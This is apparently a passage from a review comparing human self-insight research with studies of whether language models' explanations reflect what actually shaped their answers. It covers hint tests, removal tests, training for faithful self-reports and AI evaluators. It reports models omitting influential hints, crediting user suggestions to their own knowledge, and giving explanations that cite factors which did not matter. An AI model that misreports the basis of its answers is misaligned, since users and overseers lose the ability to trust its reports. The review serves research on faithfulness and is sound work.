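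Psychologists can't run this test on one person and one case, because someone who has judged a loan application can't forget it and judge it again without the savings record. This is why Nisbett and Bellows could compare only group averages.

### One case at a time

Policy capturing estimates each cue's weight across many cases, while a removal test checks whether a cue changed the decision in one case. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 50 points, and one applicant scores 40 for income, 15 for savings and 10 for years in the job. Without the income points, the total falls from 65 to 25 and the bank rejects the application. Without the savings points the total is 50, and without the job points it is 55, so the bank still approves. By the removal test, only income mattered. A regression on a few hundred applicants would give weight to all three cues, because savings and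 job history decide cases closer to the 50-point cutoff. A loan officer who says that savings count is right about the policy, even though savings didn't change the decision for this applicant.

The removal test avoids several measurement problems in the human studies, since the researcher doesn't have to assume a weighted sum or choose between raw and squared weights. But it can't show flattening, because the researcher never asks the model how much a cue mattered.

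Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an answer can change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, regardless of what the user suggests, two runs will disagree 32% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness, meaning agreement between a model's report and what its behaviour shows. A careful test repeats the question several times.

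### Hints that the model used but didn't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading features in prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the ones these features suggested, but their written reasoning didn't mention the features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

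Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Because the rates depend so heavily on which text is scored and how, small differences between models in different studies mean little.

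A bigger limitation is that these percentages cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that Chen's test and an earlier one share this limitation. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would therefore get a perfect score.

### Counting both kinds of error

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds of case. They gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, each with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had used only its own knowledge. The model then answered the same question four times without the suggestion.

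The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, or gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They left out cases in which the model gave the suggested answer in two of those four runs.

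Failing to name an influential suggestion is an omission, and naming a non-influential one is a false attribution. Zhou and colleagues combined the two error rates into

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{omission rate}+\text{false-attribution rate}}{2}$$

A model that always names the suggestion, never names it, or tosses a coin scores .50.

The study tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Here are six of the models.

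| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | .53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | .66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | .62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | .56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | .54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | .50 |

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini would have looked the most honest under the older test, but it named suggestions almost as often when they made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy.

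Even GPT-5.5's statements are hard to use, because suggestions seldom changed its answers. Only 270 of its roughly 3,400 responses were influential cases. It named the suggestion in about 150 of those and in about 700 of the others, so its reports of relying on a suggestion were right only about one time in six. It was right about 95% of the time when it reported relying on nothing, but mostly because about 92% of all its responses were not influential cases.

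The models may have misunderstood the question. The prompt didn't define "depend on", which can ordinarily mean that the model took a suggestion into account. Zhou and colleagues also gave three open models a stricter prompt, which told them to name only information without which their answer would have been different. On the same 1,708 questions, balanced accuracy rose from .53 to .57 for Qwen3-8B, fell from .69 to .67 for Qwen3-14B, and barely changed for the third model. Misunderstanding probably isn't the main problem for these models, but the researchers didn't try the stricter wording on the commercial ones.

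A model's accuracy also depends on where the information comes from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions. But when the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) contained an answer key, the model named the key in 92% of the cases where it was influential and never when it wasn't. There were only 40 influential answer-key cases, but the difference is too large to be chance. A good score on one kind of information is therefore weak evidence that a model will score well on another.

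### Answers the model would have given anyway

One question was how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, and the user suggested 32, which is correct. A version of Qwen3-8B that Zhou and colleagues had trained to report its sources answered 32 and credited the user, adding that it wouldn't have given this answer otherwise. But it had answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion.

Mistakes like this matter to someone checking a half-remembered fact, because the model's answer looks the same whether it would have given that answer without the user's suggestion or only repeated the suggestion. The user gets independent confirmation only in the first case.

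An outside observer could simply say that a suggestion mattered whenever the model's answer matches it. Zhou and colleagues found that this rule had a balanced accuracy of .94 to .99 with wrong suggestions, because a model rarely arrives at the same wrong answer by itself. With correct suggestions, the rule scored only .53 to .58 for the two Qwen models. A model can therefore easily pass a test that uses only wrong suggestions without any self-knowledge. The informative cases are those where the answer matches the suggestion but may or may not have come from it.

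A model may still have used information that the removal test labels "non-influential". For example, it might take 32 from the user even though it would have remembered the number without the suggestion. Its statement that it relied on the user would then be true, but the test would count it as a false attribution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measure dependence, not internal reliance. In two of the false attributions they examined closely, the model's reasoning did defer to the information it had received, although the model usually gave the same answer without it.

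Two pieces of information can also hide each other's influence. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models the same mathematical problem as both text and an image. In one task, either form alone was enough to produce the model's original answer in 80.9% of cases. Removing either one in such a case doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who removed only one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. The researcher also has to remove both together. With five pieces of information, there are 31 combinations to test, and each needs several runs.

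### Scoring an explanation against several factors

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, made the removal test more like policy capturing. They used one language model to list the factors in a question and to write new versions with a single factor removed or changed. They ran each version 50 times on the model under test and estimated how much each factor shifted its answers, which corresponds roughly to a captured weight. They then counted how often the model's explanations implied that each factor mattered, which corresponds roughly to a stated weight, and correlated the two measures across factors.

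One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of .03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of .64. When the question didn't mention wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help with the measurements.

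Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same combination of errors on a medical question about which long-term treatment to choose for a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice.

| Factor | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | .32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | .10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | .07 | 100% |

Across 30 questions about social bias, the correlations were .75 for GPT-3.5, .56 for GPT-4o and .62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 30 medical questions, they were .50, .34 and .30. The intervals are wide (.42 to 1.00 for the highest score), so the ranking of the models isn't reliable. All three models are also now old. The individual examples are more informative than the averages.

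This method can't show flattening either. A person might mention a minor consideration in every explanation, so citing a factor every time isn't the same as giving it a large weight. The measure of effect, Kullback-Leibler divergence, also grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the answers, which makes large effects look even larger beside small ones. If a model starts at 50% for one of two options, a shift to 60% scores .02 and a shift to 70% scores .08. Shares of variance exaggerate the difference in the same way when researchers use them for human judges.

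Explanations can leave out important factors and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

### How the errors compare with people's

When a model names information that didn't affect its answer, it makes an error like that of the family doctors, who claimed to use cues that had no detectable effect on their prescriptions. Leaving out information that did affect the answer is like job seekers understating the influence of pay. In Matton's examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made both errors at once, as human judges often do.

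The models' reports resemble the doctors' only loosely, partly because the questions differed. The doctors rated every cue on a list, which makes it easy to claim too many. Most of the models claimed too few, which was easy to do because Zhou and colleagues offered "none" as an answer. The doctors were also describing their general policy rather than one decision.

For the yes-or-no results, a rough counterpart to the slope that measures flattening is the difference between how often a model named suggestions that mattered and how often it named those that didn't. A perfect report would score 1. GPT-5 mini scored .06 (71% minus 65%), so its statements barely distinguished the two kinds of suggestion. The difference was also small for models that almost never named a suggestion. Neither pattern is the flattening found in people, because GPT-5 mini claimed to rely on most suggestions and Gemini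 3.8 Flash on almost none.

A model that omits a suggestion from its explanation isn't necessarily concealing it. Someone who hides their interest in money knows about it, but the model may have no usable information about the suggestion's effect. When a user suggested to the trained Qwen3-8B that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, the model agreed and attributed the answer to its own knowledge. Without the suggestion, it had correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. In 32 of the 50 omissions that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model likewise presented the suggested answer as something it knew. These look more like mistakes about the source of a belief than attempts to hide that source.

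Embarrassment explains other evidence even less well. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, using 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A judge who wanted to look good would do the opposite. The gap Young found between reasoning and final answers suggests withholding more strongly, because the information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. But a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap doesn't establish a motive.

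Models also underestimate how often information they haven't seen would change their answers. Javadov and colleagues gave models only the text or only the image and asked what they would answer if they had both. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. When the task was to classify films from a plot summary and a poster, a typical model changed its answer 70.1% of the time, but the typical predicted rate was below 10% on all four tasks. Many of the models may have repeated their current answer as the prediction. A prompt that didn't mention the possibility of giving the same answer raised the predicted rate on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0% for two of the models, still far below the typical rate of change.

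### Training on the results of removal

Unlike training on planted weights, training on removal tests doesn't require the researcher to know the model's policy. The researcher can get the correct report, called a counterfactual label, by comparing the model's answers with and without a piece of information.

Zhou and colleagues generated responses from a model, labelled each one by rerunning the question, and corrected only the line naming what the answer had relied on. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses. On their main test set of 105 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from .49 to .86. Omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left accuracy at .50, so the model hadn't just learned the format.

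The trained model also scored .79 on the 1,708 questions, higher than any of the eleven commercial models, which had no such training. Its accuracy on the harder cases, where its answer agreed with the suggestion, rose from .52 to .74, so it learned more than the matching rule.

Training Qwen3-8B on reasoning that mentioned influential suggestions didn't get it to name them in its final line. Its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of .74, but its final line stayed at chance (.50). The final lines in the training examples often read "none", which could have taught the model to write "none" there. But when Zhou and colleagues excluded those lines from training, the result was the same, and the model's final line named none of the 52 influential suggestions.

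Cheah and colleagues found a similar split. They inserted single words or other people's opinions into questions and trained models to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed the answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still tended to leave the insertion out. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned an influential insertion or left out a non-influential one. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as .66. In both studies, a model that could report an influence in one format didn't automatically report it in another, so researchers should train and test the format that users will read.

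Transfer between kinds of information is also uneven. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. The model improved on two kinds of information it hadn't been trained on, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt, where accuracy went from .62 to .63. Training on user suggestions alone reduced its accuracy in reporting the influence of search results from .72 to .53.

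Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of influential hints after training, up from 12%, with under 3% false alarms. Gains were only about two points when questions were reworded more generally, such as by asking for the least instead of the most. The method also did little for hints that argued against an answer. These results suggest that models learn to report particular kinds of influence more readily than influence in general.

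Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found broader transfer on a simpler task. They tested every word in a sentence to find the one that most affected a model's classification, then trained the model to name it. Before training, removing the word that a small model named changed its judgment of the sentence's sentiment 12% of the time. After training, this rose to 30%, close to the test's limit of 34%, which was the rate for the words the researchers had found. Training on one style of explanation, such as naming a word, also helped with others, such as rewriting the sentence to reverse the judgment.

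Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence that training does not simply teach a model a fixed description of how it used to behave. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a cue, and penalised it for changing its behaviour. The labels all described its behaviour before this training. The behaviour drifted slightly anyway, and where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

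They also patched internal states and found that changes in the answer correlated with changes in the report at .89. This is weaker evidence of grounding than it appears, because the request for a report contained the original question and the patch could have affected the answer and the report separately.

Planted hints are also much simpler than the influences on ordinary answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in responses to real prompts and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. After the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Models trained to predict the effects of such edits also became better at predicting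 the effects of planted hints, which they hadn't been trained on.

The trained models' predictions were only about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations but had no special training. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so this comparison gave no evidence of privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find that models had an advantage in explaining themselves, including when they had to say what removing part of the input would do. The two studies used different tasks, and it isn't yet clear which result is more typical.

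Someone who only wants to know whether a suggestion mattered will still get a more accurate answer by rerunning the question without it than by asking the model. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one such run would agree with their labels with a balanced accuracy of about .97, though this is slightly optimistic because the run was one of the four used to produce the label. Testing more pieces of information requires more runs, and some information, such as a long conversation history, is hard to remove without changing the task. A model's own report would be most useful in those cases, but it would also be hardest to check.

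## Capturing weights from realistic decisions and ratings

When a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, the weights the model gives to income, savings and age come from its ordinary training rather than being planted by the bank, and nobody knows them in advance. Policy capturing can still estimate them, because it needs only a set of cases and the decisions on them, as it did with Slovic's stockbrokers.

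### Court cases and loan applications

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) captured the policies of ten models on 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in half of the cases. GPT-5.4-mini first coded every case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and the integrity of the tribunal. Each model then decided the cases from structured profiles.

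The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and a separate one to each model's decisions, using ridge shrinkage to stabilize the coefficients. They then compared the court's weights with each model's using cosine similarity. A negative score means the two sets of weights tended to point in opposite directions.

The scores ran from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Three models scored above .82 and four scored below .09. Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted the order, so an organisation can't assume that a stronger model will weigh evidence more like the organisation does.

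GPT-5.4-mini may have scored highest partly because it coded the cues, and its coding could partly reflect how it reads a case. But Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost exactly the same without that advantage. Cosine similarity also penalizes flattening as little as a correlation does. For example, the hypothetical loan officer's stated and captured weights have a cosine of .91.

Five of the models also judged 1,000 applicants from a well-known set of German credit records, described by 20 cues. On a balanced subset of 600, their weights bore almost no resemblance to the bank's (cosines from −.25 to .06). Noise doesn't explain the mismatch, because the models' decisions were highly predictable from the cues. A regression on the cues ranked an applicant the model approved above one it rejected at least 91% of the time.

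Accuracy alone would not have shown how different those policies were. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their decisions matched the bank's records at similar rates, 52.5% and 48.3%. A regression fitted to those records matched them in 71.5% of cases.

Weller and Barkett then described the organisation's captured weights in the prompt, calling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator. In the legal cases this brought eight of the ten models closer to the court, and GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose by .91. In the credit cases all five models moved closer to the bank, but none reached a cosine above .21.

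The bank's historical policy relied on attributes that anti-discrimination law now protects. Its weights on personal status and sex (.16) and on being a foreign worker (.13) were close to its weight on housing (.16). The models' average weights on these two attributes were lower, at .08 and .11. After the models were given the bank's policy, their weight on the applicant's checking account roughly doubled, from .18 to .35. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the other.

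Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted the discriminatory part of the policy. That is plausible, but a model could also have neglected foreign-worker status because the prompt drew its attention to other cues. Housing and property would make a good comparison, since the bank gave them similar weights and nobody objects to their use. If the models neglected those too, resistance would not be needed to explain the neglect. Weller and Barkett leave open whether the resistance is specific to protected attributes.

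The study contains one small comparison of stated and captured weights. The models labelled how heavily they weighted each cue in each case, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast this with fitted weights that show the models underusing protected attributes. That was true on average, but Claude's own fitted weight before any guidance was .15, slightly above the bank's. It fell to .03 only after Claude had read the bank's policy. So the label was badly wrong if Claude gave it after reading the policy, but perhaps only exaggerated if Claude gave it before.

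One label on one attribute falls well short of a test of self-insight. Weller and Barkett leave the full comparison to future work and suggest having another model record which cues the written reasoning cites as influential. Like Matton's counts of cited factors, such a record couldn't show flattening.

### Showing a judge its own weights

In Weller and Barkett's "introspective" condition, the researchers told each model how its captured weights differed from the organisation's and asked it to correct itself. This doesn't test introspection, because the model didn't have to know or report anything about its own policy, which the researchers had already measured.

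The results were erratic. In the legal cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved .76 closer to the court, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had initially agreed closely with the court, moved .35 away. In the credit cases, Grok was told that it had approved too few applicants, and it then approved 99.5% of them.

Psychologists call this kind of information cognitive feedback. In a review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) divided it into information about the task, including how well each cue predicts the outcome, information about the judge's own policy, and information about how the two relate. Their review suggested that only task information improved judgment. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this directly in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one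 of four combinations of feedback, or none, and repeated the task.

Students who received task information did better than those who received no feedback, but students who saw only their own policy never did. Adding their own policy to the task information made no difference. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) found the same with 323 students, and found little difference between feedback given as numbers and as graphs.

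Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarises one by Newton in which people predicted school grades from four cues. Their accuracy improved only when the feedback included the cues' true validities. In another, Todd and Hammond had 72 students estimate a number from the features of a marked circle. Students who could compare their own use of the cues with the correct weights did better than students who just learned the right answer after each attempt.

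Balzer's results don't show that people already know their own weights, because people who don't know their weights may still find them useless without a target to compare them with. A student who learns that they rely mainly on a team's batting still doesn't know whether to rely on it more or less. We can therefore learn little about self-insight in people or models from cognitive feedback.

The legal study's two prompts can be roughly compared with these experiments. Eight of ten models moved in the right direction when given only the court's policy, and six did when given an account of how they differed from the court. As with the students, information about the judge's own weights seems to have added nothing. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and no condition gave a model only its own weights.

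Telling a judge to change its weights may not work well either. *Men's perceptions of women's sexual interest* describes experiments in which men showed significant insight into their own use of cues, but telling them which cues to rely on changed their judgments much less than feedback after each judgment did. Knowing how one uses cues and being able to change that use seem to be partly separate skills.

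### Stated costs and actual diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the classic comparison. They gave four models medical cases and had them diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate context window, each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers then worked out how heavily each model must weigh the possible errors for its decisions to make sense.

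If a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness $c_{FN}$ and a deferral $c_D$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{diagnose: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad \text{rule out: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad \text{defer: }c_D$$

and a consistent judge picks the lowest. Suppose a model says that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm and a deferral half as bad as one. For a patient with a 10% chance of illness, the three costs are .9, 1 and .5, so the model should defer. If it rules the illness out, it is acting as though a miss were less than five times as bad.

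The models also stated their cost ratios, once for the task in general and once while considering a particular case. The table shows how often each set of costs would have led to the decision the model made.

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the case | Fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
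| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. But two cost ratios can't overfit a large set of decisions by much, so this advantage explains little of the gap for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Llama's stated costs did almost as well as its fitted ones, mainly because no costs described its decisions well.

All four models tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. If anything, that is the opposite of flattening. However, judgments of how bad an error is aren't cue weights, and some of the fitted ratios are unreliable. In some tasks the models nearly always deferred instead of committing to a diagnosis, so their decisions there reveal little about which error they treated as worse.

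The models' policies also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the case description, the models acted as though deferral had become more costly, and fitted costs then matched 85% to 100% of their decisions. Asking a model to state its costs is another change of prompt, and its answer might accurately describe how it would decide if given the probability. Researchers could test this by comparing the stated costs with decisions made under each version of the prompt.

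There is also no observer control. "Missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm" is conventional medical wisdom, so GPT-5's statements of how bad each error is might predict DeepSeek-R1's decisions as well as DeepSeek-R1's own statements did.

### Named qualities and measured features

In the court and credit studies, the cues were already listed in the case. Answers to open questions don't come with a list of cues, so the researcher has to decide what to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. Its 1,396 participants had said how important they considered seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or creative. They then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

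The researchers let the weight that person $i$ gave to quality $k$ depend on that person's stated priority $S_{ik}$:

$$\text{weight}_{ik}=\beta_k+\gamma_k S_{ik}$$

If people reward what they say they care about, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. Chen and colleagues estimated it with three measures of each quality. The first was a text feature chosen to match the wording of the survey, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". The second combined 12 text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions of the quality. The third was based only on other participants' ratings of the model that wrote the answer.

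| Measure of the quality | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text feature | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People appear to have no insight into their priorities by the first measure but clearly have some by the last, even though both measures use the same ratings and stated priorities.

The text features were mostly poor measures. Counts of numbers and capitalised words barely predicted whether people found an answer factual, and counts of cautious phrases did not predict whether people found it safe. The last measure may have done better partly because it averages over many raters, which reduces noise. But it captures more than which models were good in general. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average $\gamma$ fell from .93 to −.06.

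The effect is still small. When a person's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, each standard deviation of that quality added an extra .85 points to their rating. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answers gained 5.56 points, and the survey hadn't asked about length.

People did reveal how they felt about length when they wrote about it in their own words. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict the weight they gave length. The method for finding such requests missed about four in five of them, so the result is based on the more explicit ones.

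Ashton scored each auditor's self-insight, but this study couldn't score individual participants because their captured weights were far too noisy. Weights captured from two halves of one participant's conversations correlated only .02 on average, which implies a reliability of about .04 for the full set. Even a perfect report would then correlate only about .2 with the captured weights. In the older studies, the stated weights were usually noisier than the captured ones.

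Language models raise the same measurement problem. Suppose a model reports that it preferred an answer because it was clearer, but word count predicts its choices in a regression. The report may still be true, because the model may be inferring clarity partly from length, which would make length a cue in Brunswik's sense. Similarly, a person can truthfully say that a hill looked far away even if it looked that way because of haze.

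Researchers therefore can't check a report about clarity against word count alone. They need a measure of clarity, such as ratings by other readers. They can ask about length in a separate question, because a developer will want to know that padding an answer raises its score, whether or not the model classifies the extra words as padding.

### Language models as evaluators

Companies and researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. These evaluators are good subjects for policy capturing because they produce a huge number of verdicts.

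In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the models doing the evaluating to judge each quality, instead of using word counts and similar features. Twenty-one models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, saying which answer was better overall and, in separate prompts, which had more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers then predicted each model's overall choices from its own attribute judgments.

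One danger of this method is that a model may call an answer clear because it likes the answer. That doesn't seem to have happened much. Two models agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments when they preferred the same answer and on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most, such as factual accuracy, where it fell to 64.2% when the models preferred different answers.

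The captured weights were reliable, correlating at .91 to .99 between halves of the data. They also differed between models, with an average correlation of .61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, weighted empathy more heavily than correctness. Because many of the 87 attributes overlap, any single weight should be interpreted as cautiously as a weight on one of several correlated cues.

A rubric can improve an evaluator's verdicts while moving its weights further from those its users intended. Cao and colleagues gave four models a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, which were mostly human preferences or benchmark answers. All four models then agreed with the labels more often. But for the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between its weights and those that fitted the labels fell from .59 to .54.

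Some evaluators' verdicts barely follow from their own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that regresses each evaluator's overall verdicts on its criterion scores. It reports earlier results in which the scores explained 74% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes the unexplained variance to considerations outside the rubric. Inconsistent verdicts would also leave variance unexplained, so a researcher should collect the verdicts again, as Hoffman did with his judges' ratings, before concluding that an evaluator used hidden criteria.

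Many rubrics list criteria without saying what to do when they conflict. If one answer is more complete and the other more concise, the evaluator has to choose its own weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open models to declare such conflicts undecided and forbade them to count which answer won on more criteria. The models correctly judged every case without a conflict, but they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts.

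Only about a quarter of these choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. All 577 of those were for the answer that won on more criteria, as equal weights would predict. These models answered without written reasoning. Models that could reason first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

Reasoning didn't solve the problem when the rubric gave no rule for conflicts. In 29.8% of 400 presentations of real text, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the weighting it had added. Nobody asked the model afterwards which weighting it had used, so this resembles an omission but isn't evidence of poor self-insight.

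In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two criteria was more important, for every pair in a rubric, and turned the answers into weights. John and Edwards listed the same technique for human judges in 1978. Yang and colleagues then tested whether scores based on these weights agreed with people's preferences. This test shows whether the stated weights are good, but not whether the model follows them when it chooses an answer by itself.

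### The comparison nobody has made

The pieces of a proper self-insight study of AI evaluators already exist. Cao and colleagues have reliable captured weights, and Yang and colleagues have a way of collecting stated ones, but none of these studies combines the two for the same model, criteria and set of answers. A combined study would first need to change the paired-comparison method by asking the model for numbers. The current method assigns the same ratio whenever one criterion beats another, however large the lead, so it can't show whether a model states flatter weights than it uses.

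Such a study would need a high baseline, because evaluators resemble one another. If the weights of any two models correlate at .61, then the average weights of the other models in Cao's comparison should correlate with a given model's weights at roughly .77. An evaluator could therefore score about .77 by describing a typical evaluator, without any self-knowledge. One could start by asking Gemma-3-27B how much weight it gives to empathy, since it appears to differ from the other models there.
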